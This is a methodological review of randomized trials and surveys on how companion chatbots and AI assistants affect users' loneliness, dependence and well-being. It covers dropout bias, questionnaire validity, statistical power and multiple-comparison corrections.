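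The timing, size and persistence of the changes make it very likely that the updates caused the reaction on the forums. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes an analysis by Do and colleagues of 30 disruptions to AI companions, after which expressions of anxiety, stress and grief rose immediately. A pattern across 30 events is hard to attribute to coincidence. It is much less clear how many users suffered, or how badly.

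The effect sizes also need careful interpretation. El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* reports a sadness effect (d) of 2.67 for Replika and 1.41 for ChatGPT, while most effects in the randomized trials are around 0.2. The researchers probably calculated these values from the share of sad posts each day. Daily shares vary much less than individual people do, so the standard deviation is smaller and d is larger.

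People's use of Replika for companionship may explain why its update hurt users more than the GPT-5 release did, but the two events also differed in other ways. Replika removed a sexual feature without warning, whereas OpenAI announced GPT-5 in advance and changed the whole model.

A comparison group makes a before-and-after study stronger. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 active Reddit users that covers the year before and the year after they first mentioned using Replika. The researchers compared similar users over time to account for some of the changes that would have happened anyway. They found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts after people started using the app. But this comparison can't fully rule out that people start using a companion just as their lives are getting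 worse.

De Freitas and his colleagues also ran surveys to find out whether users felt real loss or ordinary disappointment. They asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, a favorite app, a car, a pet and several other things. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, people expected to be about as disappointed over the companion as over the other technologies, but to mourn it more. Only the loss of a pet ranked higher. These were predictions, and people may cope better than they expect.

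In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest and found that some users objected to losing GPT-4o because they had built it into their work, and others because they felt a personal bond with it. OpenAI restored access after the protests, then announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day.

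Letting users switch back to the old version after an update seems to help only partly. In an experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), a companion that turned colder seemed less like a different being when users had this option. Even so, they reported more mourning than people whose companion had not changed (38.96 versus 16.15, d = 0.92).

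## Comparison groups and dropout

Product tests and most research trials compare one version of a chatbot with another. If every arm has a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether using one at all helps or harms people. Suppose that during a month-long trial, loneliness falls by 0.10 points across the population as spring arrives, while every version of the chatbot raises it by 0.04 points. Participants in every arm would end the month 0.06 points less lonely on average, with no difference between arms, so the chatbot would appear to reduce loneliness slightly when it had actually increased it.

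To measure the effect of using a chatbot at all, researchers need a group without one, and the result depends on what that group does instead. If its members carry on as usual, as the no-AI group did in the sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, they also miss the daily routine and attention that come with taking part. Giving them another daily task removes this difference, but the task may have effects of its own. Researchers can also have the group talk with a person, to test whether a chatbot can stand in for one, or take AI away from people who already use it, to measure how their current use affects them.

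### A companion chatbot or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University report a 21-day trial with 183 people. Some texted with the companion chatbot Replika for at least ten minutes a day, and the others played the New York Times's Mini Crossword, Wordle and Connections. Both tasks are done alone, involve typing words into a website or app, and offer something new each day. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and one researcher checked them all. Both groups did their task 6.6 days a week on average.

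The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale that covers satisfaction with friends, family and community) or in how much they thought the task had affected their relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. The researchers link this difference to a rise among the chatbot users, but it could also mean that the word games left people wanting less company.

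Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while 14 of the 65 chatbot users had kept using the chatbot. This is some evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming. But the games were hard to match, because their publisher releases a new puzzle every day and many people play for years.

The trial's main weakness is its size. With 78 people finishing in one group and 77 in the other, an effect would have to be about d = 0.45 for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than twice the effect of sycophancy on social satisfaction. The trial makes it unlikely that using Replika for ten minutes a day has a large effect on loneliness, but a small effect is entirely possible.

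### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial led by Ruo-Ning Li and Elizabeth Dunn of the University of British Columbia, with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, students texted with a chatbot called Sam, texted with a first-year student they didn't know, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in on people, like a caring friend. Students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

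Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot, Sam, did no better than the one-sentence journal on loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. If the researchers had measured only mood after each session, Sam would have appeared to work better than the journal.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can care for someone as well as receive care. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The human partner was also a fellow first-year student, who might become a friend or at least someone to recognize on campus. The trial cannot separate the benefit of talking to a human from the benefit of making such a connection, which is its main weakness as a test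 of what chatbots lack.

Dunn also cautions that students have many opportunities to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. With about 99 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect of Sam on loneliness, since a simple comparison between groups that size can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.40 or larger.

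### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and paid them to give up all AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for forbidden messages, including those sent from a phone. The researchers gave the control group a one-day ban, rather than none, to make the two groups' experiences more alike and to keep dropout from differing between them.

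Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, is about 0.01 to 0.19. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and reported more social support, but their mood and general well-being did not measurably change. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

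About 8% of the two-week group said they turned to friends, family or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as a recipe. Another 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. Asking people instead of an AI could explain the results, but participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel more connected.

The sample is also unusual, because only 1,250 of the 7,900 people screened met the criteria, which included being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend heavily on AI for work or companionship would probably have refused. The most serious weakness is uneven dropout, since 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey.

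Only Zhao and colleagues found that AI affected loneliness, but the three trials don't necessarily conflict. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations would be too small to show up in trials that can detect only effects of 0.40 or more. The trials also tested different changes. Ten minutes a day with a new companion is a small addition to someone's life, whereas a ban on all AI assistants removes a tool that people had used every day for a month or more. In the much larger study that Fortune described, loneliness rose among chatbot users relative to people without a chatbot, which is the same direction as the Stanford result.

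### How many people the trials lost

The trials differ widely in how many participants they kept.

| Trial | People assigned | Share who finished or entered the analysis | By group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | 2,539 | 39% | About 109 people left in each of the nine arms |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | 2,028 | 89% | – |
| Kirk and colleagues, single session and later survey | 1,506 | 87% | – |
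| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | 1,364 | 84% with a chatbot | 90% in the no-AI group |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | 183 | 85% | 87% chatbot, 83% word games |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks | 625 | 80% | 86% two-week ban, 74% one-day ban |

Some of the 1,558 participants missing from the ChatGPT trial quit, and the researchers excluded others because they missed tasks or left their assigned mode. These exclusions carry the same risk as dropout. In practice, the rule about modes could remove only people in the voice arms, because participants in the text arms had no voice feature to switch to. Someone who felt awkward talking aloud and typed instead might be missing from the voice results, while an equally shy person in a text arm stayed in.

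Zhao and colleagues instead kept people who broke the ban in the main analysis. In the two-week group, these were 49 of the 263 people who completed the final survey. Keeping them preserves the random comparison but may dilute the effect. If the 49 got no benefit, the effect on those who kept to the ban would be about 0.12 instead of 0.10. The true dilution is probably smaller, because even one message counted as a violation.

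Completing the study also took more work in some groups than in others. In the sycophancy trial, people with a chatbot had to complete 12 conversations, while the no-AI group only had to fill in two surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in attrition across conditions, but the published p-value matches a test of three groups, not four, so it probably covers only the three chatbot arms. If all four arms were about the same size, a gap as large as the one between 15.7% and 10% would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred trials. The comparison between sycophantic and neutral chatbots is therefore more reliable than the comparison between any chatbot and none.

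Akbulut and colleagues analyzed only people who completed all five sessions. Guingrich and Graziano also analyzed only people who finished, as they had planned in advance, but planning to exclude dropouts does not correct for any bias their absence causes.

Keeping participants in a trial takes effort and money. The Princeton team sent reminders, paid weekly bonuses of up to $10 and let participants resubmit faulty screenshots. In the Stanford trial, the group with the one-day ban lost more people than the group with the two-week ban, even though its task was easier, possibly because of pay. Participants who kept to the two-week ban earned a bonus of $80, whereas those with the one-day ban earned $5.71 and had the same surveys to answer.

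### Why equal losses can mislead

It is tempting to check for bias by comparing how many people each arm lost. But the numbers matter less than who leaves.

Suppose that 200 people join a trial comparing a warm chatbot with a terse one, and neither chatbot affects loneliness. Each arm has 50 people who run into trouble during the month and end it with a loneliness score of 3.0, and 50 settled people who end it with a score of 2.0. Twenty of the settled people in the warm arm quit because they find the chatbot cloying, and 20 of the people in trouble in the terse arm quit because they find theirs useless.

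| | In trouble, finished | Settled, finished | Average of finishers | Average of everyone assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot | 50 | 30 | 2.625 | 2.5 |
| Terse chatbot | 30 | 50 | 2.375 | 2.5 |

Both arms lost 20% of their participants, yet the warm chatbot appears to make people lonelier by 0.25 points. The same pattern of dropout could also hide a benefit. If the warm chatbot lowered everyone's loneliness by 0.25 points, its finishers would average 2.375, the same as the terse chatbot's finishers, and the trial would find no effect.

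Researchers often check whether participants who dropped out had similar starting scores to those who stayed, but starting scores would not reveal problems that began in week two.

Dropout can differ between arms without biasing the comparison. If a server failure locks a random third of one arm out of the app, the remaining people still resemble everyone assigned to that arm, and the trial loses only precision. If the same kind of people leave every arm, such as those who dislike talking to machines, the comparison is fair for the people who remain but may not apply to those who left. In the ChatGPT trial, 39% of participants remained, so its results mostly apply to people willing to talk to a chatbot every day for a month.

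Trials with human partners have an additional problem. When one student in a pair stops replying, the other loses the treatment too, even if they wanted to continue. Trials with chatbot partners avoid this problem because the chatbot does not drop out.

### How far the missing people could move a result

Researchers can calculate how wrong a result could be without assuming anything about the people who dropped out. This is easiest for a yes/no outcome. Suppose a trial asks whether people feel unable to do without their chatbot, and 10% of finishers in arm A and 15% of finishers in arm B say yes.

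If only 39% of each arm finished, and 10% of the finishers in A and 15% in B said yes, the researchers have a "yes" from 3.9% of everyone assigned to A (39% × 10%) and no answer from 61%. The true share in A is 3.9% if all the missing people would have said no, and 64.9% if they would all have said yes. For B, the same calculation gives a range from 5.85% to 66.85%. The true difference, B minus A, could therefore be anywhere from about −59 percentage points (5.85 − 64.9) to about 63 (66.85 − 3.9).

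When both arms finish at the same rate r, this becomes:

true difference = r × observed difference ± (1 − r)

The table applies this formula to the observed difference of five points. The last column replaces the worst case with the milder assumption that between 5% and 30% of the missing people in each arm would have said yes.

| Share who finish | Worst case, in points | If 5–30% of the missing would say yes |
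|---|---|---|
| 39% | −59 to +63 | −13 to +17 |
| 80% | −16 to +24 | −1 to +9 |
| 85% | −11 to +19 | +0.5 to +8 |
| 89% | −7 to +15 | +2 to +7 |

A larger trial would not narrow these ranges. With a million participants and 39% completion, the worst-case range would still run from −59 to +63, and the ordinary margin of error would widen it further. A trial with a five-point difference can rule out zero in the worst case only if more than 95% of participants finish, and none of these trials achieved that.

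The worst case is unrealistic because it assumes that every missing person in one arm would have said yes and every missing person in the other would have said no. The milder assumption is more useful and clearly separates the trials. B still comes out worse than A throughout the range at 89% completion, but at 39% the direction of the effect remains unknown even though the researchers have ruled out the extreme cases.

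Questionnaire scores have worst-case ranges too. Loneliness in the ChatGPT trial was scored from 1 to 4, so each missing answer could be off by up to three points. The difference between two arms could therefore move by up to 1.83 points in either direction with 61% of answers missing, and by up to 0.33 with 11% missing. Starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, so a typical effect of d = 0.2 would be about 0.15 points. Without assumptions about the missing participants, a trial cannot establish an effect that small even if only 11% are missing.

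### What weighting and imputation add

Most researchers assume that data are "missing at random", meaning that once the analysis accounts for what the researchers have measured, people who left would have had the same outcomes on average as similar people who stayed. Despite its name, this assumption allows for people having reasons to leave.

Weighting is one way to use this assumption. Suppose an arm has 50 people who were lonely at the start and 50 who were not, and that 25 of the lonely people and 40 of the others finish. The final scores average 3.0 for the lonely finishers and 2.0 for the others. The unweighted average for all finishers is 2.38, which is too low because more of the lonely people dropped out. Counting each lonely finisher twice (50 ÷ 25) and each of the others 1.25 times (50 ÷ 40) restores the original balance and gives an average of 2.5.

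Imputation fills in the missing answers using the answers of similar people. Researchers usually do this several times with some random variation, so that the margin of error includes the uncertainty about the missing answers. Another method, full-information maximum likelihood, fits a statistical model to whatever answers each person gave, without filling in the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues used this method, as did Zhao and colleagues.

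These methods correct only for differences the researchers measured, so they are more convincing when a trial surveys people often. For example, someone whose relationship ends in week two may report feeling lonely that week before leaving the trial in week three. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about advice-seeking every week, so people who left early had often given some answers already. They measured feeling understood by others only at the start and the end, so their analysis of that outcome has little beyond starting scores for people who left.

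Zhao and colleagues also reran their analysis with weights to account for the uneven dropout and got estimates similar in size and direction. This makes it less likely that measured differences between participants who dropped out and those who stayed produced the result, though unmeasured differences still could have.

A further check is to ask how unusual the missing people would have to be to erase a result. If the missing people in one arm differ from what the model predicts, and those in the other arm do not:

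shift needed = effect ÷ share missing

In the sycophancy trial, social satisfaction dropped by 0.19 points, and about 15.7% of people were missing. For dropout to explain the whole drop, those missing from the sycophantic arm would have to be 0.19 ÷ 0.157 = 1.2 points more satisfied than similar people who stayed. That seems unlikely on a seven-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of about 0.95, so dropout is not the main reason to doubt this result.

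The Stanford result is more sensitive to dropout. If the 26% missing from the one-day group would have been 0.39 standard deviations less lonely than expected, the effect would disappear. Busy people with active social lives might well skip a survey that paid little, so such a shift is conceivable, though 0.39 is fairly large. In the ChatGPT trial, with 61% missing, a shift of 0.16 standard deviations among the missing participants would be enough to erase or create an effect of 0.10.

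Researchers in the Stanford trial might also assume that the two-week ban, with its larger bonus, never drove away anyone who would have stayed in the one-day group. About 14% of the finishers in the two-week group would then be people who would have left if assigned to the one-day group. Researchers can't identify these people, but they can remove the loneliest 14%, recalculate the effect, and then do the same with the least lonely 14%. If scores follow a bell curve, each removal moves the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations. The effect on people who would have finished in either group then lies between −0.35 and +0.15 standard deviations. Analyzing changes from people's starting scores, which vary less, would narrow the range, but an effect of zero would still be hard to exclude.

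This method would not detect a problem in the trial of the warm and terse chatbots, because both arms lost 20% of their participants and it would remove no one. But its assumption fails in that trial, since each chatbot drove away people who would have stayed with the other.

The better solution is to lose fewer participants. Someone who stops using a chatbot can stay in the study. If researchers pay participants for completing the final questionnaire separately from the daily sessions, they can still learn how that person is doing.

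### A survey with neither random assignment nor a comparison group

For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users of its chatbot, Claude, in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, a return rate of 28%. It found that users' well-being was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that well-being was almost unrelated to time spent on Claude, the number of conversations or how long people had been users. Even the heaviest 1% of users showed no sign of lower well-being, according to HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες*.

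Anthropic's result seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that heavier ChatGPT users ended the month worse off, perhaps because the two studies measured different outcomes. Anthropic asked about life satisfaction, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships, whereas Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, contact with people, and dependence on the chatbot. Someone can be satisfied with life and still find it hard to go a day without Claude. Both findings are only correlations.

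A survey can find a correlation near zero between Claude use and well-being even when use has an effect. Suppose that each extra hour of use a week lowers well-being by 0.05 points, but that people with interesting jobs use Claude more and were happier to begin with, by 0.05 points for each extra hour. The survey would find no relationship because the two differences would cancel out.

In the Stanford trial, Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI lowered loneliness by about the same amount whether people had used it a little or a lot each day. If the same were true of Claude, comparing heavy users with light users would not reveal its effect on loneliness. Detecting that effect would require a comparison with people who did not use AI.

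Dropout matters most for Anthropic's findings on change over time. Average scores for capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24. Diario TI's *Anthropic*, a Spanish-language news article, notes that people who had cut back on Claude were less likely to return for the second survey. The real decline was larger than reported if they had cut back because they felt their skills slipping, and smaller if they no longer needed help. The participants were paid volunteers, disproportionately heavy users and subscribers, and the company wrote its own questions instead of using established scales.

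Even if everyone had returned, the decline would be hard to interpret. Many young people start a degree or a job in September, which can make anyone feel less capable. Anthropic says changes in Claude use do not explain the decline and that an observational study cannot show cause and effect. It is now preparing a study of young people that will include some who do not use Claude. Including them would help account for the time of year, although they may differ from Claude users in other ways.

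## How dependence, loneliness and attachment are measured

Most of the randomized trials used or adapted existing questionnaires, while Anthropic wrote its own questions for its survey of Claude users. Using existing questionnaires makes results easier to compare with other research, but many of them are about people, and an answer may mean something different when the question is about a chatbot.

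### The questionnaires

The ChatGPT trial used four questionnaires. The researchers scored each one by averaging a person's answers, after reverse-scoring any items where a high answer is a good sign.

| Questionnaire | Sample content, paraphrased | Range |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness scale, 8 items | How often you feel left out, or can find company when you want it (reversed) | 1 to 4; higher means lonelier |
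| Lubben social network scale, 6 items | How many friends you hear from at least once a month, or could ask for help | 0 to 5; higher means more contact |
| Affective Dependence Scale, craving items | How much you need the chatbot, and how bad you feel without it | 1 to 5; higher means more dependent |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Whether you have tried to use ChatGPT less and failed | 1 to 5; higher means more problematic |

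The trial measures socialization with the Lubben scale, which captures the size of someone's network better than the time they spend with it. The scale has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends, with answers in bands such as "three or four" and "five to eight". Someone who goes from seeing six friends every week to seeing them once a month gets the same score. A month-long trial could therefore miss a decline in contact.

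The loneliness scale also partly reflects mood, so a change in mood can look like a change in loneliness. Kirk and colleagues used the scale in the UK trial, along with the Lubben scale and questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being. When they analyzed which of the 23 questions people tended to answer alike, some of the loneliness questions grouped with those on depression and anxiety instead of those on social contact.

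The UK team measured attachment with statements adapted from research on human relationships. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 0 to 100. A single statement, about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over, measured separation distress. The self-disclosure measure was also a single statement, about feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts, so it captured comfort rather than how much people shared. Comfort was high in every arm, averaging 68 points.

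The reliance measure combined answers to two statements: wishing to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and having used its information or acted on its advice that week. The researchers pooled the answers because they were strongly correlated (r = 0.69), but someone can follow a chatbot's advice without wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions. Pooling also makes it harder to interpret the finding that emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.61 points compared with political ones, because a conversation about sleep or a difficult boss produces advice to act on, while a debate about UK policy usually doesn't.

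### Scores near the floor

In the ChatGPT trial, the first measurements averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, on scales that start at 1. Average problematic use could therefore fall by at most 0.20 points, and a drop of 0.10 would mean eliminating half of the problematic use that participants reported.

Questionnaires can also miss small increases in dependence. Someone who starts checking ChatGPT a little more often may still truthfully answer "never" when asked how often they have tried and failed to cut down.

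An average near the bottom of the scale can also hide a few severe cases. An average of 1.20 could mean that everyone answered 1 to four fifths of the questions and 2 to the rest, or that 95% of people scored 1 and 5% scored 5. The first group has almost no problem, but one in twenty people in the second needs help. Reporting how many people score above a threshold would distinguish the two.

People with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time, partly because a high score often reflects a bad day as well as a lasting problem. This is called regression to the mean, and Phang and colleagues suggest it as an explanation for findings that seem to conflict. Participants who started with little social contact used ChatGPT slightly more, and heavier use was associated with declining contact, yet these participants tended to gain contact. On all four outcomes, people with higher starting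 scores tended to show smaller increases or larger falls. Comparing randomized arms removes this problem because it affects every arm alike, but it can still make lonely people appear to have recovered during the trial.

### A baseline taken after a week

Because the ChatGPT trial's "starting" scores for dependence and problematic use come from the end of week one, adjusting for them removes part of any early effect:

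adjusted difference = final difference − slope × difference after week one

The slope is how much the final score rises for each additional point on the first score. If the engaging voice raises dependence by 0.2 points in the first week and the difference persists, a slope of 0.7 gives an adjusted difference of 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.06, less than a third of the true effect.

In the UK trial, the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour shifted people's view of it from tool towards friend by more than 14 points, one of the trial's largest effects. Kirk and colleagues found no significant change in this view over time and conclude that the view had formed within a week. If they had adjusted for the first Friday's answers, they could have missed most of the effect.

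The baseline is measured late because people cannot say how much they need a chatbot they have never used. But a randomized trial does not need a baseline to compare its arms fairly. Researchers can compare final scores directly, though the margin of error will be wider.

Researchers can also ask participants about chatbots in general before the trial. Ibrahim and colleagues did this for advice-seeking in the sycophancy trial, but left the starting answers out of their main analysis because a question about "an AI chatbot" is different from one about "your assigned chatbot". Including the answers led to the same conclusion.

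### Questions written for human relationships

The craving items originally measured dependence on a person, usually a partner. Replacing the partner with a chatbot may change what agreeing with an item means. A lawyer who drafts her letters with ChatGPT might say that she needs it and would be upset to lose it the night before a deadline. She could get the same score as someone who relies on it for comfort every evening. Scores can also understate dependence if people are embarrassed to admit missing a piece of software.

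Researchers can reduce the problem by rewriting items more thoroughly. For a study of adolescents, *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, researchers adapted the same craving items to AI, revised those that still sounded romantic and tested the wording on a small group. Five experts then judged whether each item was relevant. At least four of the five agreed on every item (a score of 0.80), and the average score was 0.96.

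Such ratings show that experts find the questions sensible, but not that a score of 3 for a chatbot reflects the same experience as a score of 3 for a partner. Stronger evidence would come from checking whether high scorers behave as dependent people would be expected to, for instance by becoming distressed during an outage or giving up other activities to keep talking to the chatbot.

The loneliness scale's questions do not mention chatbots, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may now say that she can find company whenever she wants it. Her score would improve even if she saw nobody, and researchers would have to decide whether that counts as being less lonely.

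### Guessing what the study is about

If a chatbot keeps telling participants how much it enjoys their talks, and they have to report every Friday whether they are sad that the talks are over, they can probably guess what the researchers are interested in. They may then give the answer they think the researchers expect, or avoid it to show that they are not easily won over.

A warm chatbot makes the study's purpose easier to guess than a formal one does, so the effect of guessing on people's answers doesn't cancel out between arms. Suppose 30% of people with a warm chatbot and 10% of people with a formal one guess correctly, and each adds 10 points to their answer. The warm arm would then average 2 points higher without any difference in attachment, which is a third of the UK trial's 6-point effect on separation distress.

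Ibrahim and colleagues did not tell participants which version of the chatbot they had. This makes it harder for participants to guess what the study is testing, although someone whose chatbot approves of every plan may still suspect it. Researchers can also mix in unrelated questions, ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, or measure what they do.

### When answers and behavior disagree

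| Trial | What people reported | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October analysis | No significant difference in dependence between arms | 42% more minutes a day with the engaging voice than with text |
| UK, four weeks | More separation distress with warm chatbots | No significant difference in goodbyes between warm and cold chatbots |
| Sycophancy, three weeks | Less satisfaction with social interactions | No significant difference in time spent with others |
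| Relationship advice, five days | Similar intimacy in all arms | Personal details per conversation rose faster with memory |

Minutes of use are an imperfect measure of attachment because speaking and typing take different amounts of time. Phang and colleagues still chose minutes over message counts because people who type may put several questions in one message, while people who talk tend to ask them one at a time. Either measure could make voice or text chat seem more absorbing than it is.

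A measure can work for comparing individuals but fail to distinguish between trial arms. For example, saying goodbye to the chatbot correlated with separation distress across individuals, but curiosity may have raised the goodbye rate among people assigned the coldest chatbot.

The two results in the sycophancy trial are compatible. The measure of behavior was also self-reported, since participants estimated their own social time. Phone location data or a diary filled in several times a day would be a more independent check, though more intrusive.

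In its follow-up, the Princeton team asked participants about continued use after the trial. This measure is less prone to such distortions because participants no longer have a daily task to complete or a bonus to earn. But researchers can't tell from continued use alone why people keep using a chatbot, and people can be attached to one they decide to give up.

### Classifiers as a measure

Phang and colleagues also studied behavior by running 25 automatic classifiers on the conversations. Twelve cover the user's messages, six cover the chatbot's, and the rest cover whole conversations or a message together with its reply.

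The researchers tested each classifier on only a small set of internal examples, and they treat the results as descriptions of general patterns rather than precise judgments of single conversations. The narrower classifiers run only after a broad one has found a relevant theme, so a pet name in an otherwise ordinary chat about recipes may not be counted.

Longer conversations are more likely to be wrongly flagged, because one positive message marks the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of messages, it will flag 18% of conversations with 10 messages and 55% of those with 40, even if none contains any real sign of attachment. Heavy users who have longer conversations would then seem more emotional than they are. An additional analysis adjusted for this.

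They also compared the classifiers with survey answers from about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode outside the trial. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend were more likely to express affection and seek support in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers' results partly reflect how users feel about ChatGPT.

In the trial, the classifier results agreed only partly with the questionnaire scores. People who were lonelier or had less social contact at the start showed more emotional cues. But the researchers found no similar pattern for initial scores on emotional dependence or problematic use, the two questionnaires specifically about the chatbot. One reason may be that scores near the bottom of the scale differ too little between people for a classifier to match. Another possible reason is that people can depend on a chatbot without using emotional language, as when someone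 cannot send an email without asking ChatGPT to check it.

### What a null result excludes

A result that is not statistically significant excludes only effects that the trial could have measured. When two arms have n people each, the smallest effect that a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

d = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

With about 327 people for each mode, the ChatGPT trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two modes of 0.22 standard deviations (d) at the usual 5% significance threshold. This is 2.8 × √(2/327), where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, so the difference is 0.17 points on the four-point scale. To produce it, the average person in one mode would have to answer one step higher on between one and two of the eight questions.

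The margin of error is more informative than "not significant". In this comparison it is about 0.15 standard deviations either way. If the estimated effect is zero, a harm larger than 0.15 is unlikely. An estimate of 0.10 would also not be significant, but the true effect could be as large as 0.25, which is more than sycophancy's effect on social satisfaction. To claim that two chatbots are equally safe, researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would still be harmless, then show that the estimated difference plus its margin of error is smaller than that.

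These figures count people, not answers. Five questionnaires from one person contain much less information than one questionnaire from each of five people. In the March version of the ChatGPT paper, Fang and colleagues report a regression with 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations it assumes, but only 981 people finished. This suggests that they counted each person about five times. If a person's five answers had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the true margin of error would be about twice the calculated one. Another model in that version accounts for repeated answers from the same person and shows no effects of the assigned arms.

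A null result also applies only to the length and kind of use that the trial tested. Phang and colleagues note that 28 days may be too short for emotional well-being to change, and that assigning topics and voices probably reduces emotional use, which people mostly choose for themselves outside a trial.

### Correcting for many outcomes

Researchers who test many outcomes need stricter thresholds, because some differences will look significant by chance. Suppose a trial has four outcomes with p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.045. All four are below 0.05, but how many remain significant after correction depends on which correction the researchers use.

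Ibrahim and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 4, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The smallest p-value, 0.004, is below 0.0125, but the next, 0.020, is above 0.0167, so only one result is statistically significant after the correction.

Kirk and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the reported findings on average. The method ranks the four p-values from smallest to largest and compares them, in order, with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones. The largest of the four is 0.045, which is below 0.05, so all four results remain significant.

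Statistical significance can also depend on which tests are grouped together for correction. The UK team corrected within groups of related outcomes, such as attachment or well-being. These groups differed from the preregistered ones, but the preregistered grouping gave the same pattern of results. In the sycophancy trial, the correction appears to cover the comparisons between chatbots within each hypothesis, but not across the four primary outcomes. The effect on advice-seeking had a corrected p-value of 0.034 and would not remain significant after a further correction for four outcomes. Separate corrections are defensible if each outcome addresses a separate question, but they make the evidence for this effect look stronger than it is.

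Correction also makes real effects harder to detect. With 327 people per arm, dividing the significance threshold by four raises the smallest reliably detectable effect from 0.22 to 0.26. Dividing by 16, to account for all the comparisons of mode and topic in the ChatGPT trial, raises it to 0.30.

### Harms to a small share of users

Averages are especially poor at revealing harms that affect few people, because everyone else dilutes them:

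average effect = share of people harmed × effect on each of them

| Share harmed | Effect on each person (d) | Average effect (d) | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.22 | 0.22 | about 325 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | about 1,600 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | about 6,300 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.02 | about 39,000 |

If a harm affected only 5% of users in the ChatGPT trial, it would have to raise their loneliness scores by 3.4 points each for the trial to reliably detect a difference in the average. The scale runs from 1 to 4, so no score can rise by more than 3 points.

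Counting severe cases directly works better but still requires a large trial. Detecting an increase from 1% to 2% of users would require about 2,300 people per arm. Even if researchers saw no severe cases among 327 people, the true rate could be as high as 0.9%. For a product with 400 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in early 2025, that rate would mean more than 3.5 million people.

Researchers can also test whether some groups are more easily harmed. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy had stronger effects on people with weaker social networks or more trust in AI. But detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample requires about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, so they could have missed moderate differences.

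Phang and colleagues recommend studying the heaviest users. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. A trial that randomly assigned such people to different configurations would have a much better chance of detecting harm than a larger trial of people who use a chatbot for five minutes a day.

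## Consent, ethics review and who controls the data

Randomly assigning the heaviest users to different chatbots would be a good way to detect harm, but it would expose the people most at risk. Trials of ordinary users raise a milder form of this problem, because researchers assign some participants to a version they suspect may foster dependence, and the trial is most informative if they are right.

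Ethics committees, known in the US as institutional review boards, decide whether these trials can go ahead. They ask how large the risk is, what participants know when they agree to take part, and whether one arm is clearly worse than another. They also ask who monitors the trial for problems, how easily participants can leave, and what researchers tell them afterwards.

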